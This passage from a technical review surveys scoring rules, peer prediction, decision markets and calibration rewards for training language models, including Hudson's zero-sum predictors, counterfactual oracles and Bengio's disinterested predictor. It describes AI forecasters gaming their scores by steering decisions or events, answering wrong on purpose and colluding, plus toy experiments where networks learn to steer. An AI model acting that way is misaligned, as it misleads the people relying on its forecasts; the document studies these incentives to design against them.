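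Using peer prediction instead of a fixed payment for the unchecked reports weakens the incentive to read carefully. If everyone else reports length, a careful reader loses 0.42 on each unchecked report (0.50 − 0.08) and gains 0.30 on each checked one. The payer would have to check more than 58% of reports to make careful reading worthwhile, even if it took no effort. Gao and colleagues proved that simple spot checks give stronger guarantees than a large set of peer-prediction mechanisms while requiring less access to the truth.

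Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed. The number of checks needed depends partly on how much the payer can offer for a match. In this example, multiplying that payment by ten reduces the required share of checks from 10% to 1%, if readers care only about their average payment. Random checks also need an evaluator who can recognize the right answer, and questions of taste may not have one.

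### Reporters who learn by trial and error

Even when honesty is the highest-reward equilibrium, reporters who learn by trial and error may never reach it. Learning theorists often assume that agents have no regret, meaning that in the long run their average reward is at least what the best single strategy would have given them. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, proved that this assumption does not guarantee that agents become honest.

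Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment can leave agents coordinating on empty answers. If two agents always say "yes", both earn zero. Every other strategy would also have earned zero on average against a partner who always says "yes", so neither agent has any regret or reason to change.

Feng and colleagues then studied agents that choose strategies based on the rewards each strategy has earned so far. They proved that the Correlated Agreement mechanism leads such agents to honesty if they eventually exploit the highest-reward strategy fully. The proof covers only questions with two possible answers, and it is an open problem whether any mechanism can guarantee the same for questions with more. A language model in training also adjusts to past rewards, but the theorem doesn't cover a network whose weights change with every update, or copies that share those weights.

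### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

People can also report in sequence, so that each sees the earlier forecasts. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecast in place of an observed outcome. After each report, the market ends with some probability. All but a few forecasters then receive a payment that depends on the final forecast r. Someone who reported q gets

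$$r\ln q + (1-r)\ln(1-q)$$

This is the log score averaged over the two possible outcomes, with r as the probability that the event happens. The final forecaster has seen the earlier reports and some further information. If that forecaster reasons well and is honest, anyone's best advance guess of r is their own current belief p. Someone who believes 0.7, for example, might expect the final forecast to be 0.9 with probability 2/3 and 0.3 with probability 1/3, which averages 0.7. Because the payment is linear in r, its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), the ordinary expected log score, which is highest at q = p.

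This calculation assumes the forecaster can't influence r, but later forecasters may respond to an exaggerated report. The final forecaster therefore needs enough information of their own. Empty agreement also remains possible, because if everyone always reports 100%, the final forecast is 100% and everyone receives zero, the highest payment this formula allows.

Lehmann argues that the mechanism is peer prediction in sequence, and that a market settled only by its own prices is a bubble with no underlying value. In one apparent success, people bet in a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organizers paid out according to the final prices, which were later found to be correct for 75% of the findings. But the participants had believed they were betting on the actual results, so their accuracy is no evidence that people would forecast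 honestly if they knew their payment depended only on other forecasts.

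## Forecasters who can change the outcome, 2009 to 2026

Forecasters who can influence an event can also improve their scores by making the event easier to predict. For example, an employee who has forecast that a project will finish late can delay it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, looked for payments that never give forecasters a reason to harm the payer in this way. In the worst case, this protection multiplies the payer's costs by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

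A forecast can also change events even if the forecaster does nothing else. People may use it to decide what to do, or react to it in ways that make the event more or less likely.

### Forecasts that decide what people do

Suppose a manager has to choose between action A, which succeeds with probability 0.7, and action B, which succeeds with probability 0.1. The manager asks a forecaster for both probabilities, takes the action with the higher forecast, and pays the forecaster by the Brier score. The manager can score only the forecast for the action taken, because nobody finds out how the other action would have turned out.

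If the forecaster is honest, the manager takes A, and the expected Brier loss is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If the forecaster gives A a probability of 0.05 and B its true probability of 0.1, the manager takes B, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The lie about A carries no penalty, more than halves the forecaster's expected loss, and reduces the manager's chance of success from 70% to 10%.

The convex curve behind proper rules explains the temptation. An honest forecaster expects to earn G(p), which under the Brier, log and spherical scores is lowest at p = 0.5 and highest at 0 and 1. Forecasters who can choose which event determines their score therefore prefer a predictable one, and certain failure suits them as well as certain success. (For a model that states its confidence in its own answer, the equivalent of B is a deliberately wrong answer.)

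Othman and Sandholm formalized the problem in 2010. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), their main result is that if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that a single forecaster leads the decision maker to the best action.

Markets have the same weakness. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each possible action and earn money by improving on the previous forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a project manager choosing between two developers. The market forecast is a 60% chance that developer A will finish on time and an 80% chance that developer B will. One expert believes that A's chance is 70% and B's is 80%.

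If this expert corrects the forecast for A, the manager still hires B, and the expert earns nothing for the correction. If the expert also lowers the forecast for B below 70%, the manager hires A. Under the Brier score, the expert then expects to earn 0.01 for the correction, while the chance that the project finishes on time falls from 80% to 70%.

### Random choices and reweighted scores

Chen and colleagues found a payment that removes this incentive. The decision maker chooses at random, giving every action at least some chance, and divides the forecaster's score by the chance of the action taken. If action a has chance $d_a$, and s is a strictly proper rule that scores the forecast $q_a$, the expected payment is

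$$\sum_a d_a \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[s(q_a)]}{d_a} \;=\; \sum_a \mathbb{E}[s(q_a)]$$

Because the chances cancel out, forecasters expect the same total score as if the decision maker could take every action and score every forecast, so they gain nothing by influencing the choice.

Suppose the manager takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. An honest forecaster now has an expected loss of 0.21 + 0.09, or 0.30. Giving A a probability of 0.05 raises the expected loss to 0.72. The manager then takes A only 10% of the time, but the loss on those occasions is multiplied by ten.

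To get honest forecasts, the manager must sometimes take the worse action, which lowers the chance of success from 70% to 64%. Taking B only 1% of the time would raise it to 69.4%, but a Brier loss of up to 1 would then become a loss of up to 100. Chen and colleagues proved that a payment can be strictly proper only if every action has some chance of being taken. If an action has no chance, two forecasters who disagree only about that action expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment can make each of them strictly prefer their own honest report. Chen and colleagues also showed that if the chance of some action can come arbitrarily close to zero, there is no limit to what the decision maker might have to pay.

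Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action at random, and may not know the exact probability that they will take each action. In machine learning, very small probabilities also require very large amounts of training data, because honest forecasting depends on evidence from the rare actions. In simulations without these problems, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used strictly proper payments to train several agents, each with part of the relevant information, to solve a repeated decision problem (*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*).

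### A share in the result

A decision maker who doesn't want to choose at random can instead give the forecaster a stake in the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) studied an expert who recommends an action, which the decision maker always takes, and forecasts its outcome. They proved that to give the expert no reason to lie, the payment must amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

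For example, each share could pay 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails, with m shares costing m²/2 in total, so each additional share costs more than the last. An expert who expects success with probability p earns pm − m²/2 on average, which is highest at m = p, so they buy a number of shares equal to their forecast. Their expected profit is then p²/2, which is 0.245 for action A and 0.005 for action B, so they also recommend A.

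This payment is closely related to the Brier score. If y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

$$2\left(m\,y - \tfrac{1}{2}m^2\right) = y - (m-y)^2$$

The right side is the Brier reward plus a bonus of 1 for success. It has the same form as the bonus that Shuford and colleagues gave students who supplied a correct answer.

A share can reveal only the expected value of the recommended action. Suppose one action always produces a partial success worth 0.5, while another is equally likely to produce complete success, worth 1, or complete failure, worth 0. Both have an expected value of 0.5. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that no proper payment can give the expert a strict incentive to report which of these the decision maker should expect. Paying for a forecast of each outcome's probability would again give the expert a reason to recommend predictable actions. In their example, the best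 action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, and another action always leads to the same bad outcome. If the Brier score is scaled so that a perfect forecast earns 1, an honest expert expects to score 1 for the bad action and only 1/m for the best one.

If there are several experts, none can be allowed to bet against the project, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice. The decision maker also has to put a number on how good each outcome is. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker values or how honestly they can report it. For example, if the number comes from a satisfaction survey, an expert with a share in the project benefits from anything that raises the ratings, including pressuring respondents.

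An expert may also care about the decision for reasons unrelated to the score. For example, a consultant might hope to run one of the projects. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) models this situation and derives scoring rules that still make honesty the best choice.

### Forecasts that move the event

A public forecast can influence an event even if nobody uses it to choose between actions. A forecast of high inflation, for example, may lead people to buy goods early, which drives prices up. Such forecasts are called performative.

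Suppose that publishing a forecast of p makes an event's probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The only accurate forecast is then p = 0.6, where 0.3 + 0.5p equals p. Its expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the probability to 0.8 and has an expected loss of only 0.20, even though it is wrong by 20 percentage points. The expected loss for any forecast is 0.30 − 0.10p, so raising the forecast always improves the expected score.

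Oesterheld and colleagues use self-consistency as the standard of honesty. A forecast is self-consistent if it matches what the forecaster believes after accounting for the forecast's own influence. If f(p) is the event's probability after a forecast of p, a self-consistent forecast satisfies f(p) = p.

The convex curve shows why the best-scoring forecast usually isn't self-consistent. The expected reward is now G(p) + (f(p) − p)G′(p), and its slope is

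$$f'(p)\,G'(p) + \bigl(f(p)-p\bigr)\,G''(p)$$

At a self-consistent forecast, the second term is zero, so unless the forecast is 0 or 1, it can have the best score only if the first term is also zero. The first term is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no influence on the event, or if the curve G is flat at that point, as it is at 50% under the Brier score.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a situation where that probability is the only self-consistent forecast but another forecast has a better expected score. This can happen even when the event's probability changes less than the forecast does. They also showed that if the function relating the forecast to the event's probability is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the chance that the best-scoring forecast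 is self-consistent is zero, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

### The size of the error

If the best-scoring forecast lies between 0 and 1, the slope above must be zero there, which gives the size of its error:

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}$$

Under the Brier score, the right side is f′(p)(p − ½), so the error grows with the forecast's influence and with its distance from 50%, and is at most half of the greatest influence. The table shows results under the Brier score when 80% is the only self-consistent forecast and the event's probability moves by a fixed fraction of any change in the forecast.

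| Influence | Best-scoring forecast | Resulting probability | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 83.8% | 80.4% | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 82% | 8 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 86% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 96% | 4 |

The error shrinks again when the influence is very strong, because the event then follows the forecast. A small error can therefore accompany a large change in the event's probability. In the last row, the forecast is nearly accurate because the forecaster has raised that probability from 80% to 96%.

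Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, where the forecast influenced the outcome probabilities through a randomly chosen linear function. In the 948 runs that finished, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, and it was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. These are toy models, and they don't measure how strongly real forecasts influence events.

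The direction of the error depends on how people react to the forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) compares two kinds of events. Forecasters do best by exaggerating when events move toward the forecast, and by understating their confidence when a confident forecast makes the event less certain, as in an election where supporters of the apparent winner stay at home. Chan measures honesty in both cases against the event's original probability. That standard is questionable for the election, because in Chan's model an honest forecast of 80% would lower the candidate's chance to 69%.

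Chan also considers audits that penalize misreporting. In the table row for an influence of 0.2, an expected penalty of 5.4 times the squared misreport lowers the best forecast from 90% to 81%. A fixed salary combined with such a penalty would remove any incentive to misreport. But the auditor has to recognize an inaccurate forecast without relying on the outcome, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose an audit's penalty on an AI system.

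### A rule that limits the error

For a yes-or-no event, the payer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a curve whose slope G′ is always small compared with its curvature G″. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential curve. If G′(p) is $e^{kp}$, then G′/G″ is 1/k, so the error is the influence divided by k. With k = 50 and the earlier probability of 0.3 + 0.5p, the forecaster does best by reporting 62%, which makes the actual probability 61%.

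The drawback is that the penalty for misreporting depends heavily on the true probability. With k = 50, a small misreport lowers the expected reward about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. Training on this reward would therefore do little to make a model accurate near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a tight limit on the error has this problem, and that it gets exponentially worse as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given level of influence.

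A rule that ensures accurate forecasts may also affect what happens. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a bank run, and readers withdraw their money if the forecast worries them. The probability of a run after a forecast of p is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The exponential rule above gives the 90% forecast the best score, so the AI would forecast about a 90% chance of a bank run, and its readers would make the forecast come true. Under the mirror image of this rule, the AI would forecast about 10%. Both forecasts would be nearly accurate, but the 90% forecast would probably ruin the bank.

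### Training without credit for influence

These problems arise because the forecaster receives credit for changing the outcome. Training can avoid this by holding the outcome's probability fixed while it adjusts the forecast. Suppose an event's probability is 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. If a developer publishes a forecast of 100%, the event happens 80% of the time, and the developer retrains the model to match that frequency. Publishing 80% lowers the probability to 70%, publishing 70% lowers it to 65%, and the forecasts approach 60%, the value at which the forecast equals the event's probability.

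Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining and a similar form of gradient descent lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. Prediction markets in which each trader has little influence on the price also lead to such forecasts. The starting point can determine which forecast results. In the bank example, a first forecast of 55% leads to later forecasts that approach 10%, while a first forecast of 65% leads to ones that approach 90%. Training doesn't favor a result for being easier to predict.

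Reinforcement learning can reward a model for influencing the events it forecasts. If the model publishes a forecast and receives the Brier reward once the outcome is known, the average reward is −0.20 for forecasts of 100% and −0.24 for forecasts of 60%. Training then makes forecasts of 100% more common, even if nobody intended the model to influence the event. Training on historical outcomes avoids this, because a forecast made today can't change them.

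Hudson describes ways a model could still come to steer events. It might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Developers or market competition might favor models with the best records, including those that improved their records by changing events. A model trained only on historical data might also generalize badly and start influencing outcomes to raise its score once it is able to.

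### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a different solution in 2017 for oracle AI, a system that answers questions but doesn't act on its own. Their counterfactual oracle receives a score only when a random device has hidden its forecast from everyone until the outcome is known. If people read the forecast, the reward is the same whatever the forecast was. A forecast that nobody has read can't influence the event, so a proper scoring rule gives the oracle a reason to forecast honestly what would happen if nobody read its answer.

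Suppose an event has a probability of 0.4 if nobody reads the forecast, and 0.3 + 0.5p if people read a forecast of p. The oracle does best by always forecasting 0.4. When people read that forecast, the event's probability rises to 0.5, so the forecast is accurate only if nobody reads it. This may be good enough for estimating how many people will fall ill if the government does nothing, but it is less useful for someone who has to decide what to do after reading the forecast.

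The method also requires people to be willing to do without some forecasts. If the device hides one forecast in a hundred, the oracle has to make about a hundred forecasts for each score it receives. Hiding more forecasts provides more training data but makes the oracle less useful.

Copies of the oracle could create another problem. Suppose people read one copy's forecast of an event while the device hides another copy's. If the published forecast is 100%, the event's probability rises to 80%, and the hidden copy can forecast 80% with an expected loss of 0.16. If the published forecast is 60%, the hidden copy's expected loss is 0.24. Training that rewards the copies for their total score would therefore favor influencing the event. The developer would have to hide every forecast that could affect the outcome, or make sure a published forecast gets no credit for another copy's score.

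### Two predictors in a zero-sum contest

Hudson's solution is to have two or more predictors compete under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, which gives each predictor its own score minus the average score of the others. The predictors forecast what would happen under each action the decision maker could take. For each action, the decision maker believes the most favorable forecast, and then takes the action that looks best.

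Suppose two predictors know that action A succeeds with probability 0.7 and action B with probability 0.1. If both are honest, the decision maker takes A, and each expects a payment of zero. If one gives A a probability of 0.05, the decision maker believes the other and still takes A, and the liar loses 0.42. If one gives B a probability of 0.9, the decision maker takes B, and the liar loses 0.64. If both give A a probability of 0.05, they earn zero, but either could gain 0.42 by telling the truth about A.

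Making an action's result easier to predict helps both predictors equally, so subtracting one's score from the other's cancels the benefit. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and all predictors are honest about it. The predictors have no reason to lie about other actions, but no strict reason to be accurate about them either. Hudson also proved that, among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules have this property. Such an incentive for honesty is therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

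The decision maker can get honest forecasts for more actions by choosing at random among those they find acceptable. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this doesn't require any chance of taking a catastrophic action. To handle many actions, the decision maker can divide them into two groups, ask which group leads to the better result, and repeat with that group. With 1,000 actions, this takes about ten comparisons.

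Forecasts for specific actions also reduce direct influence on the event, if the actions cover everything people might do in response to the forecast. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks which restaurant to choose for lunch but doesn't specify a dish. A predictor could then influence what the professor orders. For example, it could forecast that they won't enjoy the meal, which leads them to choose something cheap.

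### Shared knowledge and collusion

Hudson's proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. If some don't, the incentive to influence the decision can return. Suppose two predictors both know that A succeeds with probability 0.5. One also knows that B succeeds with probability 0.4, while the other believes B's chance is only 0.1. If both report honestly, the decision maker takes A, and the better-informed predictor gains nothing from knowing more about B. But it can make the decision maker take B by raising its forecast for B to 0.51. Its forecast is then wrong by 0.11 and its rival's by 0.30, so it expects to gain about 0.08. The example of the two developers has the same problem.

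Collusion is the other danger. The predictors' total payment is always zero, so lying together neither raises nor lowers it. If two predictors both give A a probability of 0.05, each still receives zero, and the decision maker takes B. Any shared interest in B, however small, then makes the joint lie worthwhile. Each predictor could still earn 0.42 by breaking the agreement, so the method depends on predictors taking this opportunity. Copies of one model may not do so if training rewards them for a common goal. With more than two predictors, Chun and Shachter's result also applies, so some of them can profit at the expense of the rest if their beliefs differ.

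Two predictors who have the same information and don't collude can also divide the work more simply. One can recommend an action in return for a share in the result, and the other can forecast that action's outcome under an ordinary proper rule, so the forecaster doesn't influence the decision. Unlike Hudson's method, this requires a number for how good each outcome is.

### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the zero-sum payment on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Another network, with random weights, determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker used the forecasts to choose an action, usually one with good predicted outcomes. The training method calculated how changing the forecasts would alter this choice, which gave the networks a direct incentive to influence it.

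Networks trained on the ordinary log score learned to steer the decision maker toward predictable actions, which made them more accurate than the zero-sum networks about the actions it took. Their average accuracy across all eight actions improved early on but then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. The distortion reinforced itself because a network could improve its score by making a poorly forecast action less likely, and correcting the forecast would have made that action more likely again.

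Hudson compared this with two versions of the zero-sum payment. In the first, the network competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. In the second, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two different forecasts, which competed with each other. In both versions, accuracy across all actions and the quality of the decision maker's results kept rising.

A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to influence the decision. The version with two different forecasts removed this behavior faster and more completely than ignoring the forecast's effect on the decision during training. The version with identical forecasts did about as well as ignoring the effect, as expected, since the two methods produce nearly the same updates. A developer who can exclude the effect from the training signal may therefore get most of the benefit without a contest.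 The contest matters more when the developer has to train on whole outcomes and can't separate a forecast's accuracy from its influence.

The experiment only weakly tests the assumption that predictors share the same information, because the different forecasts came from one network. The networks were also much smaller than language models and received a direct signal that rewarded influence. The experiment therefore shows what happens when training can follow this incentive, but it shows little about how often a language model would discover the incentive by trial and error.

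### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to exclude this incentive from training. Their design is part of the Scientist AI project at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. The predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating starting beliefs on all the data.

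The data are divided into facts and claims. Direct measurements and mathematical proofs count as facts, while most text enters as a record that someone said something. The predictor has to explain why people said these things and treats the truth of their statements as a separate, unknown variable. This is meant to keep it from imitating people's goals or repeating whatever they say.

The central requirement is that no part of training may reward or select a predictor because of what its forecasts cause. Developers often save several versions of a model during training and release the one that performs best. If publishing a forecast of p makes the event's probability 0.3 + 0.5p, a version that forecasts 100% gets a better Brier score on average than one that forecasts 60%. Choosing the version with the better record would reward influence, even if training never rewarded it. Bengio and colleagues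 require developers to select versions using only the fixed data. Developers may include the observed effects of published forecasts in the data for a later training run, but only as further facts to explain.

The predictor can still forecast its own influence. It treats the publication of a forecast as an action, and estimates the event's probability given that action. A separate program then looks for a forecast q that satisfies

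$$q = Q\bigl(\text{event} \mid \text{publish } q\bigr)$$

where Q is the predictor's estimate. In the example, Q is 0.3 + 0.5q, so the program publishes 60%. This is the self-consistency condition of Oesterheld and colleagues, but here the predictor doesn't choose the solution. If there are several, as in the bank example, the program chooses among them according to explicit criteria that people can inspect, and could prefer the forecast that makes a bank run least likely. If there is no solution, it can publish the forecast that comes closest. It can also withhold a forecast if the predictor estimates that publishing it would be too likely to cause harm.

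### What the safety argument assumes

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of this:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C \times R$$

To define R, they group randomly initialized predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply this share by 1,000, the limit would be one in a million.

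How reassuring the formula is depends on the values of R and C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate danger consistently across many questions, and few random predictors would do that. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that favors harmful consequences. A predictor that generalizes badly, as Hudson describes, might still become dangerous without such a signal. They expect this to be rare, but their proof has to assume that training doesn't greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors.

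The limit also applies only to harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, so it doesn't cover a single forecast of 100% where 60% would have been accurate. Protection against that kind of steering depends on how closely the predictor approaches its training target and whether the program finds the self-consistent forecast.

Other assumptions are that neither the data nor the starting beliefs favor a particular outcome, and that nobody selected the data so that honest forecasts based on them would cause harm. The predictor's honesty is relative to what it can infer from its data, so its forecasts may miss a danger that the data don't reveal.

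The proposal sets requirements for the system that separates facts from claims but doesn't include a finished method for building it. It also calls for a predictor trained from scratch, though Bengio and colleagues suggest that experiments with adapted versions of existing language models could provide evidence for the approach. Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the effects of its published forecasts would violate the central requirement.

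The safety argument covers a single predictor. An agent that uses the predictor's forecasts to choose its actions can still pursue goals, and several predictors could influence each other's forecasts. Bengio and colleagues leave both situations to future work.

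## Scoring rules as training rewards for language models, 2022 to 2026

A reward for honest confidence is useful only if the model has some information about whether its answers are right. Early experiments suggested that it does. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question and then judge whether its answer was true. The probability it gave to "true" helped predict whether the answer was right. In the same year, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, using its actual success rate as the target. This kind of training needs an estimate of the right confidence for each example, and Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues point out in *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) that the result can't be better than those estimates. Training with a scoring rule doesn't need them, because the reward is computed from the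 model's stated confidence and whether its answer was right.

Later stages of training damaged this ability. Damani and colleagues, citing OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023), note that reinforcement learning often erodes calibration. One cause is training on human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer. Leng and colleagues, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), found that such reward models favor answers that express high confidence, so the model being trained is rewarded for sounding sure. They proposed two ways to retrain the reward model to prefer confidence that matches correctness. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested both on trivia questions, the expected calibration errors (ECE) were 0.33 and 0.36, about the same as the 0.35 of an ordinary model asked for its confidence.

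### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way developers test models has a similar effect. The first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text, already produces errors on facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, for example, one should expect the model to make up at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but most tests give no credit for that. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

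Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One says it doesn't know the rest, while the other guesses and gets three more right. The second ranks higher, 73 points to 70, although it made 27 false statements and the first made none. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more tests for false statements won't help much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

They propose changing the scoring of the existing tests. Each question would come with a confidence threshold t and an instruction to answer only above it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). To see where this penalty comes from, call it λ and let p be the probability that the answer is right. Answering then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Setting that equal to t gives λ = t/(1 − t), and the expected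 reward for answering becomes

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. With a threshold of 50%, the guessing model in the example would fall to 46 points, while the other would still score 70.

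Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if, at any confidence threshold, it answers when its probability of being right exceeds the threshold and abstains otherwise. A tester can check this by comparing accuracy at different thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence estimate. Ideally, the penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does in practice, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the application and the users. Even an arbitrary threshold allows objective grading if the question states it. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls such tests "open rubric" evaluations.

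### From thresholds to a scoring rule

The threshold reward tests only whether a model's confidence lies above or below t. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned it into a reward for a stated probability. The model always answers and states a confidence q, and a program treats the answer as an abstention at every threshold above q. The final reward is the threshold reward averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

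The penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, so they first rescale the rewards. Multiplying all three by 2(1 − t) doesn't change when answering pays. A right answer is then worth 2(1 − t), a wrong one −2t, and an abstention still 0. (Wu and colleagues also add 2t − 1 to each, which averages out to zero.) Only thresholds below q count as answers, so the average rewards are

$$\text{right: } \int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2, \qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2$$

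This reward is the Brier reward plus 1 for a right answer, so it is another proper scoring rule built from a mixture of decisions.

### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* uses the log score without a bonus for right answers. The model first writes an answer, which training treats as fixed. The reward affects only the confidence that follows, so the model can't learn to improve its score by answering badly. When Damani and colleagues instead rewarded a model's whole output for calibration alone, it learned to give empty answers with 0% confidence.

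The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. To avoid infinite penalties, Bani-Harouni and colleagues treated 0 as 0.001 and 10 as 0.999, so the log score could not fall below about −6.9. They then rescaled the reward to run from −1 to 1 and trained Llama-3-8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The table includes the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

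| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

The probe is a small network that learns to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. Its ECE was slightly lower than that of the stated confidence here, and it was also lower on the four other models tested. The difference was large on Qwen-2.5-3B, where the ECE was 0.019 for the probe and 0.148 for the stated confidence. But the stated confidence was better than the probe at separating right answers from wrong ones on four of the five models.

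The results on unfamiliar questions were mixed. On medical exam questions, training on trivia lowered the ECE from 0.448 to 0.115, compared with 0.210 for the probe. On questions about everyday knowledge, the ECE rose slightly after training, from 0.282 to 0.293, but the AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64.

### Correctness minus the Brier loss

Damani and colleagues train the answer and the confidence together. Their method is called RLCR, for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

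$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

This is the same reward that Wu and colleagues later derived from thresholds. It also equals, up to a factor of 2, the payment to an expert who buys shares in the project they recommend. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64.

One might expect the Brier term to cost some accuracy, since a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has no Brier loss. Damani and colleagues proved that the reward nevertheless favors honest attempts. Their theorem has two parts:

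1. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability p that the answer is right.
2. Among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right.

For the Brier score, one line of algebra proves both. The expected Brier loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

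The last term is zero only if q = p, which gives the first part. The remaining term, p², increases with p, which gives the second part. Choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong over one with a 50% chance of being right lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.25, but it also lowers the expected reward for correctness by 0.5. An answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, while a deliberately wrong answer gets at most 0.

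However, the incentive to improve is weak on hard questions. Raising the probability of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 if the reward is for correctness alone. Going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Shuford and Brown's students faced a similar incentive.

The general version of the proof shows how large the bonus for a right answer has to be. Let the bonus be λ and let S(q, c) be the loss under any smooth proper rule. An honest model then expects

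$$W(p)=\lambda p-p\,S(p,1)-(1-p)\,S(p,0)$$

As p rises, the honest report changes too, but a small change in the report has no effect on the expected loss because the report is already the best one. The slope is therefore

$$W'(p)=\lambda-\bigl[S(p,1)-S(p,0)\bigr]$$

More accurate answers never earn less if the difference in brackets is at most the bonus λ for every p. Under the Brier score, that difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 is just large enough. With a bonus of 0.5, the honest reward would be p² − 0.5p, and a model that was less than 50% sure would do better by answering wrongly on purpose. Under the log score, the difference has no upper limit, so no fixed bonus is enough.

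The theorem identifies the best policy for a model that can tell how likely each answer is to be right, where "right" means accepted by the checker. It doesn't guarantee that training will find this policy.

### The HotpotQA experiment

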